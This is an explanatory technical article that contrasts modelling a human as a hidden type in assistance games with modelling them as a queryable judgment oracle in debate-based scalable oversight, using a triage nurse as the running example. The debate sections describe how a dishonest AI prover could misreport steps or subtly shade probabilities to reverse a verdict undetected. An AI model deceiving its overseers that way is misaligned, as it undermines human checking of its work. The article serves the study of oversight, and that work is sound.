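# Modelling a person as a judgment oracle that can be queried, instead of as the holder of a hidden type

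## What is the difference between a hidden type and a judgment oracle?

An AI system that acts for a person, or works under a person's supervision, needs a formal model of that person. The model must specify what the system does not know about the person and how it can find out. Two such models are common in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The first, from game theory, represents the person as having a *hidden type*, a fixed private parameter, usually written θ, which the system infers from what the person does. The second, from the theory of computation, represents the person as a *judgment oracle*, a function that returns an answer to each question. The system can collect these answers without seeing how they are produced.

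For example, a hospital might want a system that sorts telephone callers as its experienced triage nurse does. For each caller, the nurse learns 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the caller has chest pain or is over 65, and decides between "now" and "can wait". The nurse sorts well but cannot state the rule, and the few maxims offered under questioning do not cover the nurse's own decisions. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so even a long career shows how the rule applies to only a small fraction of them.

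### The nurse as the holder of a hidden type

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to analyze games in which the players do not know each other's circumstances. The running example in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by combining everything private about a player into one list of attributes, called a type. A firm's type lists its production costs, its financial resources and its information about the rival. Chance draws all the types at the start from a probability distribution that every player knows, and each player then sees only their own. Players'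 beliefs about each other's beliefs follow from that distribution by conditional probability.

Types can represent many kinds of ignorance. Players may not know what outcomes actions lead to, what other players prefer, or what moves an opponent can make, and Harsanyi argued that all of these reduce to not knowing the payoffs. This approach assumes that players' beliefs come from a shared probability distribution over types, and Harsanyi had to treat separately the players whose beliefs don't fit one.

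An assistance game has this structure with the private information all on one side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple

⟨S, {A_person, A_system}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of states of the world, such as which caller is on the line and how long the queue is.
- A_person and A_system are the actions open to the person and to the system.
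- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible types, and R(s, a_person, a_system; θ) is the reward, which depends on the type θ.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The person sees θ and the system does not. In each round, both see the current state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. This shared reward gives the system a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explicitly connect this setup to Harsanyi. They recast one such game, the off-switch game, as a signalling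 game, in which an informed player sends messages to an uninformed one. The messages in this case are the person's preferences between possible acts.

For the nurse, θ might be a list of 20 weights, one for each fact about a caller, plus a threshold above which the answer is "now". It could also be much richer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) allows θ to be any information that encodes the goal, so for a programming task it could be the set of tests that the code should pass. The paper's own game is set in a version of the building game Minecraft, where θ is the complete plan of a house and Θ has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ members, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

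However large Θ is, θ is the only thing the person knows that the system does not, which makes the problem much simpler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the system's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each possible type. The system can therefore act the same way after any two histories of calls that lead to the same state and the same belief.

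### Reading a choice as evidence

To form that belief, the system needs a theory of how a person of a given type behaves. The usual one supposes that people tend to choose the better action but sometimes slip, and that they slip more often when little is at stake. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the value of action a in state s to a person of type θ. Then the probability that this person chooses a is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ))

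where the sum runs over all the actions a′ on offer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a person "noisily expert". The number β sets how reliable the person is. As Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, spell out, when β is close to 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks only among the best actions, with equal chances if several tie. Bayes' rule then turns an observed choice into a new belief:

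P(θ | s, a) = P(a | s, θ)·P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | s, θ′)·P(θ′)

Suppose that the nurse can be of only two types, cautious or sparing, and that the system starts with a probability of 0.3 for cautious. A caller reports mild chest pain and nothing else. To a cautious nurse "now" is worth 1 here and "can wait" is worth 0; to a sparing nurse the values are the other way round. With β = 2, a cautious nurse says "now" with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and a sparing nurse with probability 0.12. The nurse says "now". The new probability of cautious is

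(0.88 × 0.3) / (0.88 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.7) ≈ 0.76.

A second "now" on a case of the same kind would take it to about 0.96.

The answer also changes the system's predictions about callers nobody has mentioned. Suppose the two types disagree in the same way about a feverish infant. The first answer raises the system's probability that the nurse would send this caller through at once from 0.35 to 0.70, solely because the system assumes that one parameter governs both cases.

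The result also depends on β, which the system has to be given or estimate. With β = 0.5, the same "now" would raise the probability of cautious only from 0.3 to 0.41.

Some choices reveal little about a person's type, whatever the value of β. If both types of nurse would send a caller with crushing chest pain straight through, the system learns nothing about the nurse's type by watching it happen. Lazarski and Fisac analyse a less obvious case, in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block to the side is the only good move if the goal is the first shape, while placing it to the side or on top is equally good if the goal is the second. Let b be the robot's prior probability for the first shape. When the person places a block to the side, that probability rises to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot takes the person to be.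 With b = 0.25 that is 0.4, still under a half, so the robot goes on to build the second shape, and a person who wants the first has no move that will stop it.

The person can solve this problem by acting with the robot's inference in mind, provided the robot interprets the action accordingly. The noisy-choice formula as used so far describes someone who acts as though no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this behaviour is generally not part of the best pair of strategies, since a person can gain by giving up some immediate reward to give the robot more information. Lazarski and Fisac's robot therefore assumes that the person foresees how a simpler robot would respond to each move, and in their class of games this is enough to identify the person's goal in a single step.

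The triage nurse is an awkward fit for a teacher in this sense. In the assistance game, the person "observes" θ, but this requires only that their choices can depend on θ, which is true even of a nurse who cannot put the rule into words. Choosing the most informative example is harder because it takes some grasp of how one's own θ differs from the alternatives the system might infer, so a nurse could sort callers very well and still choose examples poorly.

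### The nurse as an oracle

The word "oracle" comes from Alan Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), which considered machines that could consult an outside source for answers they could not compute. Turing specified only that this source "cannot be a machine". The article *Alan Turing* quotes this remark and mentions an interpretation in which the oracle represents human intuition. Mathematicians have mostly used oracles to study what becomes computable when certain answers are given.

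Oversight theory, which studies how people can check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, models a person as an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines an oracle as a function from strings of bits to a single bit. A program with access to the oracle can submit a string, called the *query*, and receive the answer in one step. The program represents instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle represents human judgment together with any other outside feedback, such as search results or camera images.

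The nurse fits this definition almost literally. A caller is a string of 20 bits and the verdict is one more. In general notation the nurse is a function

H: X → Y

where X is the set of questions, here the 1,048,576 possible callers, and Y is the set of answers, here "now" and "can wait". A program that plans the day's ambulance runs might put each of 300 callers to H before it decides anything.

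This version of H is deterministic: the same caller always gets the same verdict. Real people waver, so the theory also has a *stochastic oracle*,

H: X → ΔY

where ΔY is the set of probability distributions over the answers. For some borderline caller, H might give "now" with probability 0.9 and "can wait" with probability 0.1. A query returns one answer drawn from that distribution, and in the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, each query brings a fresh and independent draw. A program can then recover the 0.9 by repetition, and a hundred queries would typically locate it to within about 0.03. Independence is a lot to ask of a nurse who remembers having heard the same case ten minutes ago.

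The program has only *black-box access* to H, meaning it sees H's answers but not what produces them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes oracles this way, as functions whose inner workings nobody can see, and gives human judgment and an external database as examples. If the program had the nurse's rule as a formula, it could see which of the 20 facts matter and ignore the rest. With black-box access, it can only submit callers and record the nurse's verdicts. The nurse doesn't need to be able to explain the rule, because the model doesn't use explanations.

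A query counts as one step of computation in the formal definition, but in practice it takes up a skilled person's time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Having an expert read a whole contract closely to produce a single training label would be prohibitively expensive. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) therefore aim to solve a broad class of problems with few queries to human judgment.

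In debate, a form of oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Both the systems and the judge query the oracle H, but the 2023 work interprets the systems' queries as predictions of what a person would say. Only the judge's queries go to an actual human rater, so only those count toward the number of human judgments needed.

### The two models side by side

| | The nurse as a hidden type | The nurse as an oracle |
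|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Which member θ of a known set Θ the nurse holds | The verdict H(x) on every caller x not yet put to the nurse |
| What one answer reveals | Something about θ and, through θ, about other callers | The verdict on that caller, or one draw from H(x) if the nurse is stochastic |
| What the system must assume beforehand | The set Θ, the prior, the form of the reward and a model of how the nurse chooses | The form of the questions and answers and, for a stochastic nurse, independent draws |
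| What remains for the nurse once learning is over | Nothing to tell, if θ is static | A verdict on any caller the system has not asked about |

The oracle model assumes much less than the hidden-type model, so it supports fewer predictions. After a deterministic nurse has given verdicts on ten thousand callers, the system has no information about the verdicts on the other 1,038,576. At one caller a minute, eight hours a day, the nurse would need about six years without a day off to judge the full list. Predicting the remaining verdicts requires an added assumption about H, for instance that callers who differ in a single fact usually get the same answer.

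A mistake also means something different in each model. Under the noisy-choice formula, people sometimes slip and choose against their own values. With β = 2, a cautious nurse makes such a slip 12 per cent of the time by saying "can wait" about the caller with mild chest pain. The system's reward depends on θ, so the slip does not change which decision is right. In the oracle model, H(x) itself defines the right decision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this point about formal work on debate, in which human judgments define what is correct. That paper has the human check claims instead, so it needs a separate bound on how often the human makes an error in checking.

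A person's judgments can still be wrong even when the definition leaves out error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. That argument has to assume that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions people actually judge. To check this assumption, the hospital would have to compare the nurse's verdicts with what later happened to the callers, and neither θ nor H supplies that information.

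The last row of the table has practical consequences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version of the assistance game with a learning phase, in which the person and the system take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the system acts alone. In their example, the two make paperclips and staples, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the person puts on paperclips. The person can make only two items, while the system can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The system's choice depends only on its average estimate of θ. It makes 90 paperclips if the estimate is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each if it is in between. Once the system has learned a nurse's θ, the nurse could keep taking calls, but only as additional labor.

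This finality comes from the choice to hold θ fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the person observes a possibly different θ in every round and the system sees only the person's action. The two can learn to signal to each other better, but the system never stops needing the signals. The oracle model doesn't guarantee that the system will keep needing the nurse, either. In the scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, people answer queries only during training. In use, the two AI systems still debate, and the first one's output stands unless the second points out a flaw.

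The result therefore depends heavily on Θ, the set of types the system considers. If the real nurse combines the 20 facts in a way that no member of Θ allows, for example by treating fever as alarming only in callers who have recently travelled, Bayes' rule will still divide all of the probability among the wrong types, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them. A larger Θ reduces that risk. If Θ contained every possible way of sorting the 1,048,576 callers, θ would be the nurse's function H, and the prior alone would determine what a verdict on one caller implies about the next.

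## Can each model be rewritten as the other?

A modeller can turn any hidden type into a judgment oracle and any judgment oracle into a hidden type. Both translations are exact, but after the second, predictions rely entirely on the prior.

### From a type to an oracle

Laidlaw and colleagues write the system's rule for how people behave as π(a | s, θ), the probability that a person of type θ takes action a in state s. Fixing θ leaves a function from states to probability distributions over actions,

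H_θ(s) = π(· | s, θ),

which has the form of the stochastic oracle H: X → ΔY. For a nurse whose type is 20 weights and a threshold, H_θ is the sorting rule itself. Under the noisy-choice formula, the same type gives a nurse who wavers over callers close to the threshold.

The rule π can be wrong about people. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several versions of it against the moves of real Minecraft players, using cross-entropy, which is lower when a version gives those moves more probability. A simulated player trained to maximise reward with some randomness, roughly as the noisy-choice formula assumes, scored 12.23. One trained to imitate recorded players scored 1.89, or 2.13 without a memory of earlier moves. The state alone was therefore not quite a complete query for these players, and the oracle's input would also have to include what had happened so far.

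Translating a hidden type into an oracle also discards information. Under the noisy-choice formula, a nurse with β = 2 who values the right verdict at 1 gives each answer with the same probability as a nurse with β = 1 who values it at 2, if both value the wrong verdict at 0. The nurses differ in how much they care and how reliably they choose, but they are the same oracle. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) uses separate hidden parameters for goals and biases, and cites earlier work showing that behaviour does not always determine both.

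### From an oracle to a type

In the other direction, let θ be the oracle's whole table of answers, and let the reward be

R(x, a; θ) = 1 if a = θ(x), and 0 otherwise.

The nurse's table has one bit for each of the 1,048,576 callers, so it would fit in 128 kilobytes. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, a number with 315,653 digits. For a stochastic nurse, the table would list a probability for each caller instead of a bit.

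Suppose that the system starts by giving every table the same probability, which amounts to treating each verdict as a separate coin toss. After ten thousand verdicts it can discard every table that disagrees with any of them. For any caller it has not asked about, exactly half of the remaining tables say "now". The same thing happens whenever the prior treats callers as independent:

P(θ(x′) = now | θ(x) = now) = P(θ(x′) = now).

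The nurse now has a type, and the system can predict no more than it could with a bare oracle.

### The prior does the generalising

Going further requires a prior over functions that links callers to each other. One such prior rules out most functions. If the nurse adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ tables remain, and a verdict on one caller gives information about many others.

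This excludes some simple rules. A nurse might send a caller straight through only for fever with recent travel or for chest pain over the age of 65. In a linear rule, the weights for fever and travel must together exceed the threshold, and so must those for chest pain and age, so all four add up to more than twice the threshold. But fever over the age of 65 is not enough, and neither is chest pain with recent travel, so the same four weights must also add up to no more than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction, and no linear rule fits this nurse.

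A Gaussian process keeps every table possible and makes similar callers likely to get the same verdict. Give each caller an unseen urgency score, and let the nurse say "now" when the score is positive. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, in which two callers who differ in d facts have a correlation of 0.9^d. Then

P(now for x′ | now for x) = 1/2 + arcsin(0.9^d)/π.

A single answer of "now" raises the probability of "now" from 0.50 to 0.86 for a caller who differs in one fact, to 0.61 for one who differs in ten, and to 0.54 for one who differs in all twenty. Replacing 0.9 with 0 restores the independent table. The designer picked 0.9 without observing the nurse, and also chose to weight all 20 facts equally, so a difference in chest pain matters no more than any other.

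De Peuter and Kaski write that assuming a class of reward functions is "not particularly restrictive", since the class could contain every reward function. If it does, the prior over the class has to be restrictive, or the assistant will learn nothing about new cases.

### How a system coped with 10⁴⁰⁰ types

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game shows how much a good choice of structure can help. The houses that their system, AssistanceZero, has to infer come from a collection built by people, so it trains on ordinary walls, floors and roofs. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. To judge whether to place a block, the system therefore needs only the probability that the block belongs in that spot, not the probability of a complete house.

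A neural network estimates these probabilities from the moves so far, one for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. It therefore outputs 11,000 numbers instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. The network has also learned how parts of a house go together. For example, when the assistant had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

On houses it had not seen in training, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house itself and cut a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together, built at most 7 per cent. In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

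The experimenters in that study showed players the house as a transparent blueprint on the screen. θ therefore existed as a file before it became any player's private information, and the players had no tacit knowledge to convey. The result is good evidence that a system can infer an enormous type when its designers know the type's format. For triage, the equivalent of the house collection would be the complete rules of many nurses, which the nurses cannot supply.

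### Possibilities the system cannot list

Suppose the nurse also notices whether a caller can finish a sentence without stopping for breath, but this isn't one of the 20 facts. Two callers with identical entries can then get different verdicts. A deterministic table can't represent this, and a system that models the nurse as stochastic will attribute the difference to randomness in the nurse's judgment. More data can't correct this mistake because Θ doesn't include breathing.

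Economists call this condition unawareness. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, define it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In their model, each participant has a separate set of types for every level of awareness. For example, suppose two contractors bid on a project with three cost items, a, b and c. One has thought only of a and b, and reports costs of 23 and 41. The other has thought only of b and c, and reports 38 and 29. A mediator tells both that there are three items, and each must extend their earlier report without contradicting it, so the first contractor might add 16 for c. The process ends when nobody has anything to add.

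Pram and Schipper prove that, with payments modelled on second-price auctions, honest reports lead to the best outcome given everything the participants are jointly aware of. The planner cannot describe the outcome rule in advance, because that might require concepts the planner lacks, but can promise an efficient outcome. The calculation omits any item that neither contractor thinks of.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes a learner that starts without some of the variables and actions it needs. In one example, a senior pharmacologist objects to a prescription because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait. The learner has no variable for that trait, so it adds one to its model and keeps what it has already learned. Innes and Lascarides considered giving the learner an unlimited stock of hidden states from the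 start, but objected that these states would not correspond to meaningful concepts, so the learner could not ask the expert about them. The proof that their learner reaches near-optimal behaviour assumes an infallible expert who knows the whole problem.

The oracle model avoids part of this difficulty because it needs a format for questions but no list of possible functions. If the question is a recording of the call, the nurse can react to the caller's breathing even if nobody listed it as a factor. But the 20-bit summary omits the breathing, so if that is the question, neither model can account for it.

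### Can a private variable hold a skill?

In one sense it can, because a 128-kilobyte table would let a system reproduce every verdict the nurse would give on the listed callers. But the table holds only the results of the nurse's skill for a fixed set of questions. Adding a 21st fact doubles the table's length and leaves half of the entries blank, though the nurse can still answer the new questions.

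A more useful θ would be much smaller than the table and give the right verdict on callers nobody had listed. The formal equivalence does not show that such a θ exists for this nurse, or that the designer's Θ includes it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing a set of truths.

The nurse could not report θ either, because a million verdicts are too many to fit in a message and the nurse cannot state a shorter rule. De Peuter and Kaski make a similar assumption about their example, an architect whose goal for a new house is "usually tacit and complex". They still represent the goal as a hidden parameter.

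### Why auctioneers ask questions

Economists met the reporting problem in combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a left and a right shoe, each worth very little without the other. A bidder's valuation v therefore needs an entry for each of the 2^m possible bundles of m goods. With 30 goods, a full report would take more than a billion numbers. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) treats this valuation as the bidder's privately observed "type".

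Auction theorists therefore treat v as an oracle. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, defines the two usual kinds of question:

- A *value query* names a bundle S, and the answer is v(S).
- A *demand query* names a price pᵢ for each good, and the answer is a bundle S that maximises v(S) − Σ_{i∈S} pᵢ.

Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. A moderate number of them can simulate a value query, but for many natural classes of valuation, simulating a demand query takes more than a moderate number of value queries.

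Blum and colleagues credit Noam Nisan with an example of this power. Suppose Ann values a bundle at the sum of what she would pay for each good in it, while Ben's valuation could be anything. The auctioneer asks Ann for her value of each good, then quotes those values to Ben as prices and asks what he would buy. Ben picks the bundle that maximises his value minus Ann's, so giving him that bundle and Ann the rest produces the highest total value. For 30 goods, this takes 31 questions.

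Nisan and Segal proved that, without such structure, any method that always finds the best division requires, in the worst case, at least as much communication as sending one bidder's complete valuation. This holds for every kind of question, even if the bidders are honest.

Let M be the set of all goods. The core of the argument for two bidders is to pair a first bidder who has valuation v with a second who has the mirror valuation v*(S) = v(M) − v(M∖S). If the first bidder gets S and the second gets the rest, the total value is v(S) + v(M) − v(S) = v(M), whatever S is.

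Suppose that two valuations, v and w, each paired with its own mirror, led to the same conversation, which ended with the first bidder getting K. Each bidder answers only from its own valuation, so pairing v with the mirror of w, or w with the mirror of v, would also produce that conversation and K. For K to be best in the first mixed pair, v(K) − w(K) must be at least as large as v(S) − w(S) for every bundle S. For K to be best in the second, v(K) − w(K) must be no larger than v(S) − w(S). So v and w differ by the same amount on every bundle. Since both give the empty bundle a value of 0, they are identical, which means that different valuations must lead to different conversations.

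Accepting an approximate answer helps little. Selling everything as one lot to the higher of two bidders guarantees half of the best possible total value. For 30 goods, any method that guarantees more than half needs at least 155 million bits of communication in the worst case. Nisan and Segal conclude that reducing communication requires knowing beforehand what class the valuations belong to. If the goods are substitutes in a certain technical sense, one price per good is enough. If the auctioneer knows only that each extra good adds less value the more a bidder already has, finding the exact best division again takes exponentially many bits.

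Nisan and Segal trace their question to Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices summarise local knowledge too large to send to a central planner. They proved that any method that finds the best division of goods must also find prices that support it. However, when the value of one good depends on which others come with it, each bundle can have its own price.

These are worst cases. In the simulations in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002), the share of the bidders' information that the auctioneer had to collect shrank as the number of goods grew. However, collecting even a small share of a billion numbers can still take a great many questions.

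### Deciding without learning the function

Blum and colleagues connected auctions to learning theory, in which a learner tests an unknown function by submitting examples and seeing the results. A value query is such a test, but the learner wants to recover the function and the auctioneer only wants to divide the items well. Suppose a collector will pay $100 for a complete set and at most $50 for anything less, and a rival will pay at most $50 for the whole set. The collector should get everything, so the auctioneer doesn't need to know the exact values of the smaller bundles.

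Learning a valuation exactly can take far more queries than finding the best division. In one of their constructions, each of two bidders has a secret bundle and accepts any bundle with at least as many goods, except the secret bundle itself. With 30 goods, learning this valuation exactly can take more than 145 million value queries, because the secret bundle could be almost any bundle of its size. Finding the best division takes about nine queries. The auctioneer finds the first bidder's minimum size by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, then finds two different bundles of that size that the bidder accepts. If the second bidder rejects the goods left over from the first bundle, either there are too few of them, in which case no division can please both bidders, or they are the second bidder's secret bundle. In either case, it is optimal to give the first bidder the other bundle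 and the second bidder the rest.

A valuation can be easy to state but very hard to discover through queries. Blum and colleagues arrange the goods in a square grid. One bidder is content with any full row and the other with any full column, but every row crosses every column, so they cannot both be satisfied this way. Each bidder would also accept one other bundle, set by tossing a coin for every good. The first bidder's bundle is all the goods that came up heads, and the second's is all the tails. With 900 goods, each bidder could describe their wishes by listing 31 bundles. An auctioneer limited to value queries would need over 500 million on average to find the division that satisfies both, and the number needed is still exponential if demand queries are allowed. Black-box access is inefficient here compared with asking the bidders for their lists, but the nurse has no such list to give.

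A prior over types still helps a questioner choose what to ask. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example with one good and two bidders, whose values are (2, 1), (4, 3) or (6, 5) with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The auctioneer posts prices until exactly one bidder wants the good. A price of 5 is the most likely to succeed at once, but if it fails, two pairs of values remain possible, and the expected number of rounds is 1.85. A price of 3 is less likely to succeed at once, but a failure reveals the true values, because both bidders want the good if the values are (6, 5) and neither does if they are (2, 1). The expected number of rounds is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65. The trained system took 1.65 rounds, and the Bayesian rule it was compared with took 1.85.

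### Language models as stand-ins for bidders

Recent work has a language model answer some of the questions on the bidder's behalf. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this to university courses in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*. A student writes one paragraph about what they want, such as classes close together and no two courses on similar topics. The language model reads the paragraph and answers a series of questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. A second model learns the student's valuation from these answers. It is designed so that adding a course never lowers a schedule's value, which is another case of structure put in by hand.

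In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3 per cent over what their initial form entries would have produced. An existing method, which asks the student 20 questions directly, raised it by 14.2 per cent. The language models picked the right schedule more than 71 per cent of the time, and the training method tolerates such errors as long as accuracy stays above 50 per cent.

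In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), Huang, Lock and colleagues tested the idea in auctions of six goods. A conventional program that used value and demand queries needed about ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75 per cent of the best possible total value. A language model that also guessed the values of bundles it had not asked about needed four, and one that began with an open question needed two. To learn a valuation exactly, the conventional program needed about ten fewer exchanges than a hybrid of the two approaches.

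The language model takes the place of the prior over functions. If it is told that a bidder at a farmers' market likes only red fruit, it can estimate values for bundles that nobody has mentioned, without a designer having to specify how fruits relate to each other. Neither study shows how well these estimates would fit actual people, because language models also simulated the people in both. Huang and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o mini, for the bidders and their proxies, so each proxy started with much the same assumptions as the bidder it questioned. They found that a model from another company interpreted the bidders' descriptions similarly, but this shows agreement between language models, not how well they would predict a human bidder.

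## What does oversight theory prove about a person who can only be queried?

Oversight theory studies how to check the result of a long task that an AI system has finished, when the task depended on a person's judgment at many points and the checker must avoid asking the person about every point again. Its central theorems show that the number of questions the checker asks need not grow with the length of the task, even if the checker knows nothing about the person's judgment in advance.

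### A program that consults a person

The theory describes the task as a program M that sometimes queries an oracle O, and the pair is usually written M^O. For the triage nurse, O is the function H.

Suppose that a new dispatch system has sorted 10,000 callers, and the hospital wants to know whether the system's verdicts differ from the nurse's on at most 500 of them. M queries the nurse about one caller at a time, compares each verdict with the system's and keeps a running count of disagreements. It outputs "yes" if the final count is at most 500. Running M directly requires 10,000 verdicts from the nurse, which would take three weeks at one a minute for eight hours a day.

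In a debate about M's output, the AI system that argues for "yes" is prover A and the one that argues for "no" is prover B. They predict the nurse's verdicts, and only the verifier, a simple procedure that enforces the rules, can question the actual nurse. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. A writes out the whole computation, with a verdict for every caller and the count after each one.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
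3. The verifier checks only that step. If the step is a sum, the verifier does the sum. If it is a verdict, the verifier asks the nurse. A wins if the step is right.

Suppose the true number of disagreements is 620. To arrive at 500, A must misreport at least 120 verdicts or get some arithmetic wrong, and B needs to find only one error. If "yes" is the right answer, A can write out the true computation, and B has no error to point to. The side with the right answer can therefore always win, and the nurse answers at most one question however long the log is.

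Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for every program and every deterministic oracle. If M takes T steps and its questions are l bits long, the honest prover's work is of order T log T and the verifier's is of order l log T. The result holds even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. In a second version, A gives only the computation's state at the halfway point, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the disputed half. Fourteen rounds are enough to narrow 10,000 steps down to one.

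The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists for the honest side, which gives AI systems trained against each other a reason to argue for the truth. It does not show that training will produce that strategy. It also assumes that the provers predict the nurse perfectly. If B wrongly expects the nurse to contradict one of A's entries, B will point to a correct step and lose a debate it should have won. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an approximate copy of the oracle would suffice for the provers.

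The protocol is also limited to tasks where A can write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. It saves the nurse's time but does not extend the nurse's judgment to tasks that nobody could check.

### Why the proof has to work for any oracle

Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover's answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially many steps. If the theorem applied to programs that consult a person, a second prover would be unnecessary.

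The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they are also defined for other numbers, such as x = 3 and y = 5. The verifier works in a finite field, such as the remainders after division by a large prime, and asks the prover about a randomly chosen point. Two different polynomials of degree 20 in one variable can agree at no more than 20 points. In a field with a billion elements, a false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 50 million chance of surviving a random check.

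This method requires a value for every part of the computation at points other than 0 and 1. If M contains the formula "fever and recent travel", where 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", the verifier can compute its value at fever = 3 and travel = 5. If M instead asks the nurse, the verifier would need a verdict on a caller whose fever is 3, and no such caller exists. Extending the nurse's table of verdicts to a polynomial would define the missing value, but at a typical point that value is a weighted sum of all 1,048,576 verdicts, so the nurse can't supply it by considering a single case.

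A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because the equality fails with probability one for a randomly chosen oracle. Guan and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

Adding a competing prover restores the result. A problem in PSPACE is equivalent to deciding whether player A has a first move in a game such that, for every reply by player B, A has a second move, and so on, ending in a win for A. The two provers can play this game, and the verifier checks only the final position, in which every value is an ordinary 0 or 1. If the verifier needs a verdict from the nurse to decide who won, it therefore asks about a real caller. The argument uses no fact about the oracle, so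 it holds for every oracle.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used this argument when they proposed debate in 2018. But perfect play can take exponentially long, even for the honest side. The protocol in which B points to a single step is part of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *doubly-efficient debate*, so named because the honest provers need little more time than M and the verifier needs far less.

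### When the person wavers

For a stochastic oracle, A cannot write out the one true computation, because the nurse might answer differently each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the provers generate the computation together. For each step of M:

1. A states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the steps so far. If the next bit is a verdict, p is how likely the nurse is to say "now".
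2. A and B each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The fractional part of their sum is z. The bit is 1 if z ≤ p, and 0 otherwise.
3. B can stop the debate if it thinks p is wrong. The verifier then collects r answers to this one question. A loses if the share of 1s differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and wins if it does not.

If B never stops the debate, the last bit is the result, and the nurse answers no questions. The numbers d and r are settings of the protocol.

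For example, if p is 0.9 and the provers choose 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33, so z is 0.33 and the nurse's simulated verdict is "now". If at least one prover honestly chooses at random, z is random, so neither prover can steer the outcome alone.

A can still cheat a little by shading every probability by less than the verifier would notice. Over a long computation, these small errors could add up and reverse the result. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that for every input x and every alternative oracle O′,

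|P(M^O(x) = 1) − P(M^O′(x) = 1)| < K · max_z |P(O(z) = 1) − P(O′(z) = 1)|

where z ranges over all possible questions. If the nurse's probabilities shift by at most one percentage point, M's probability of saying "yes" shifts by less than K points. When A shades its probabilities, the effect is the same as replacing the nurse with a slightly different one, and the condition limits how much that can matter.

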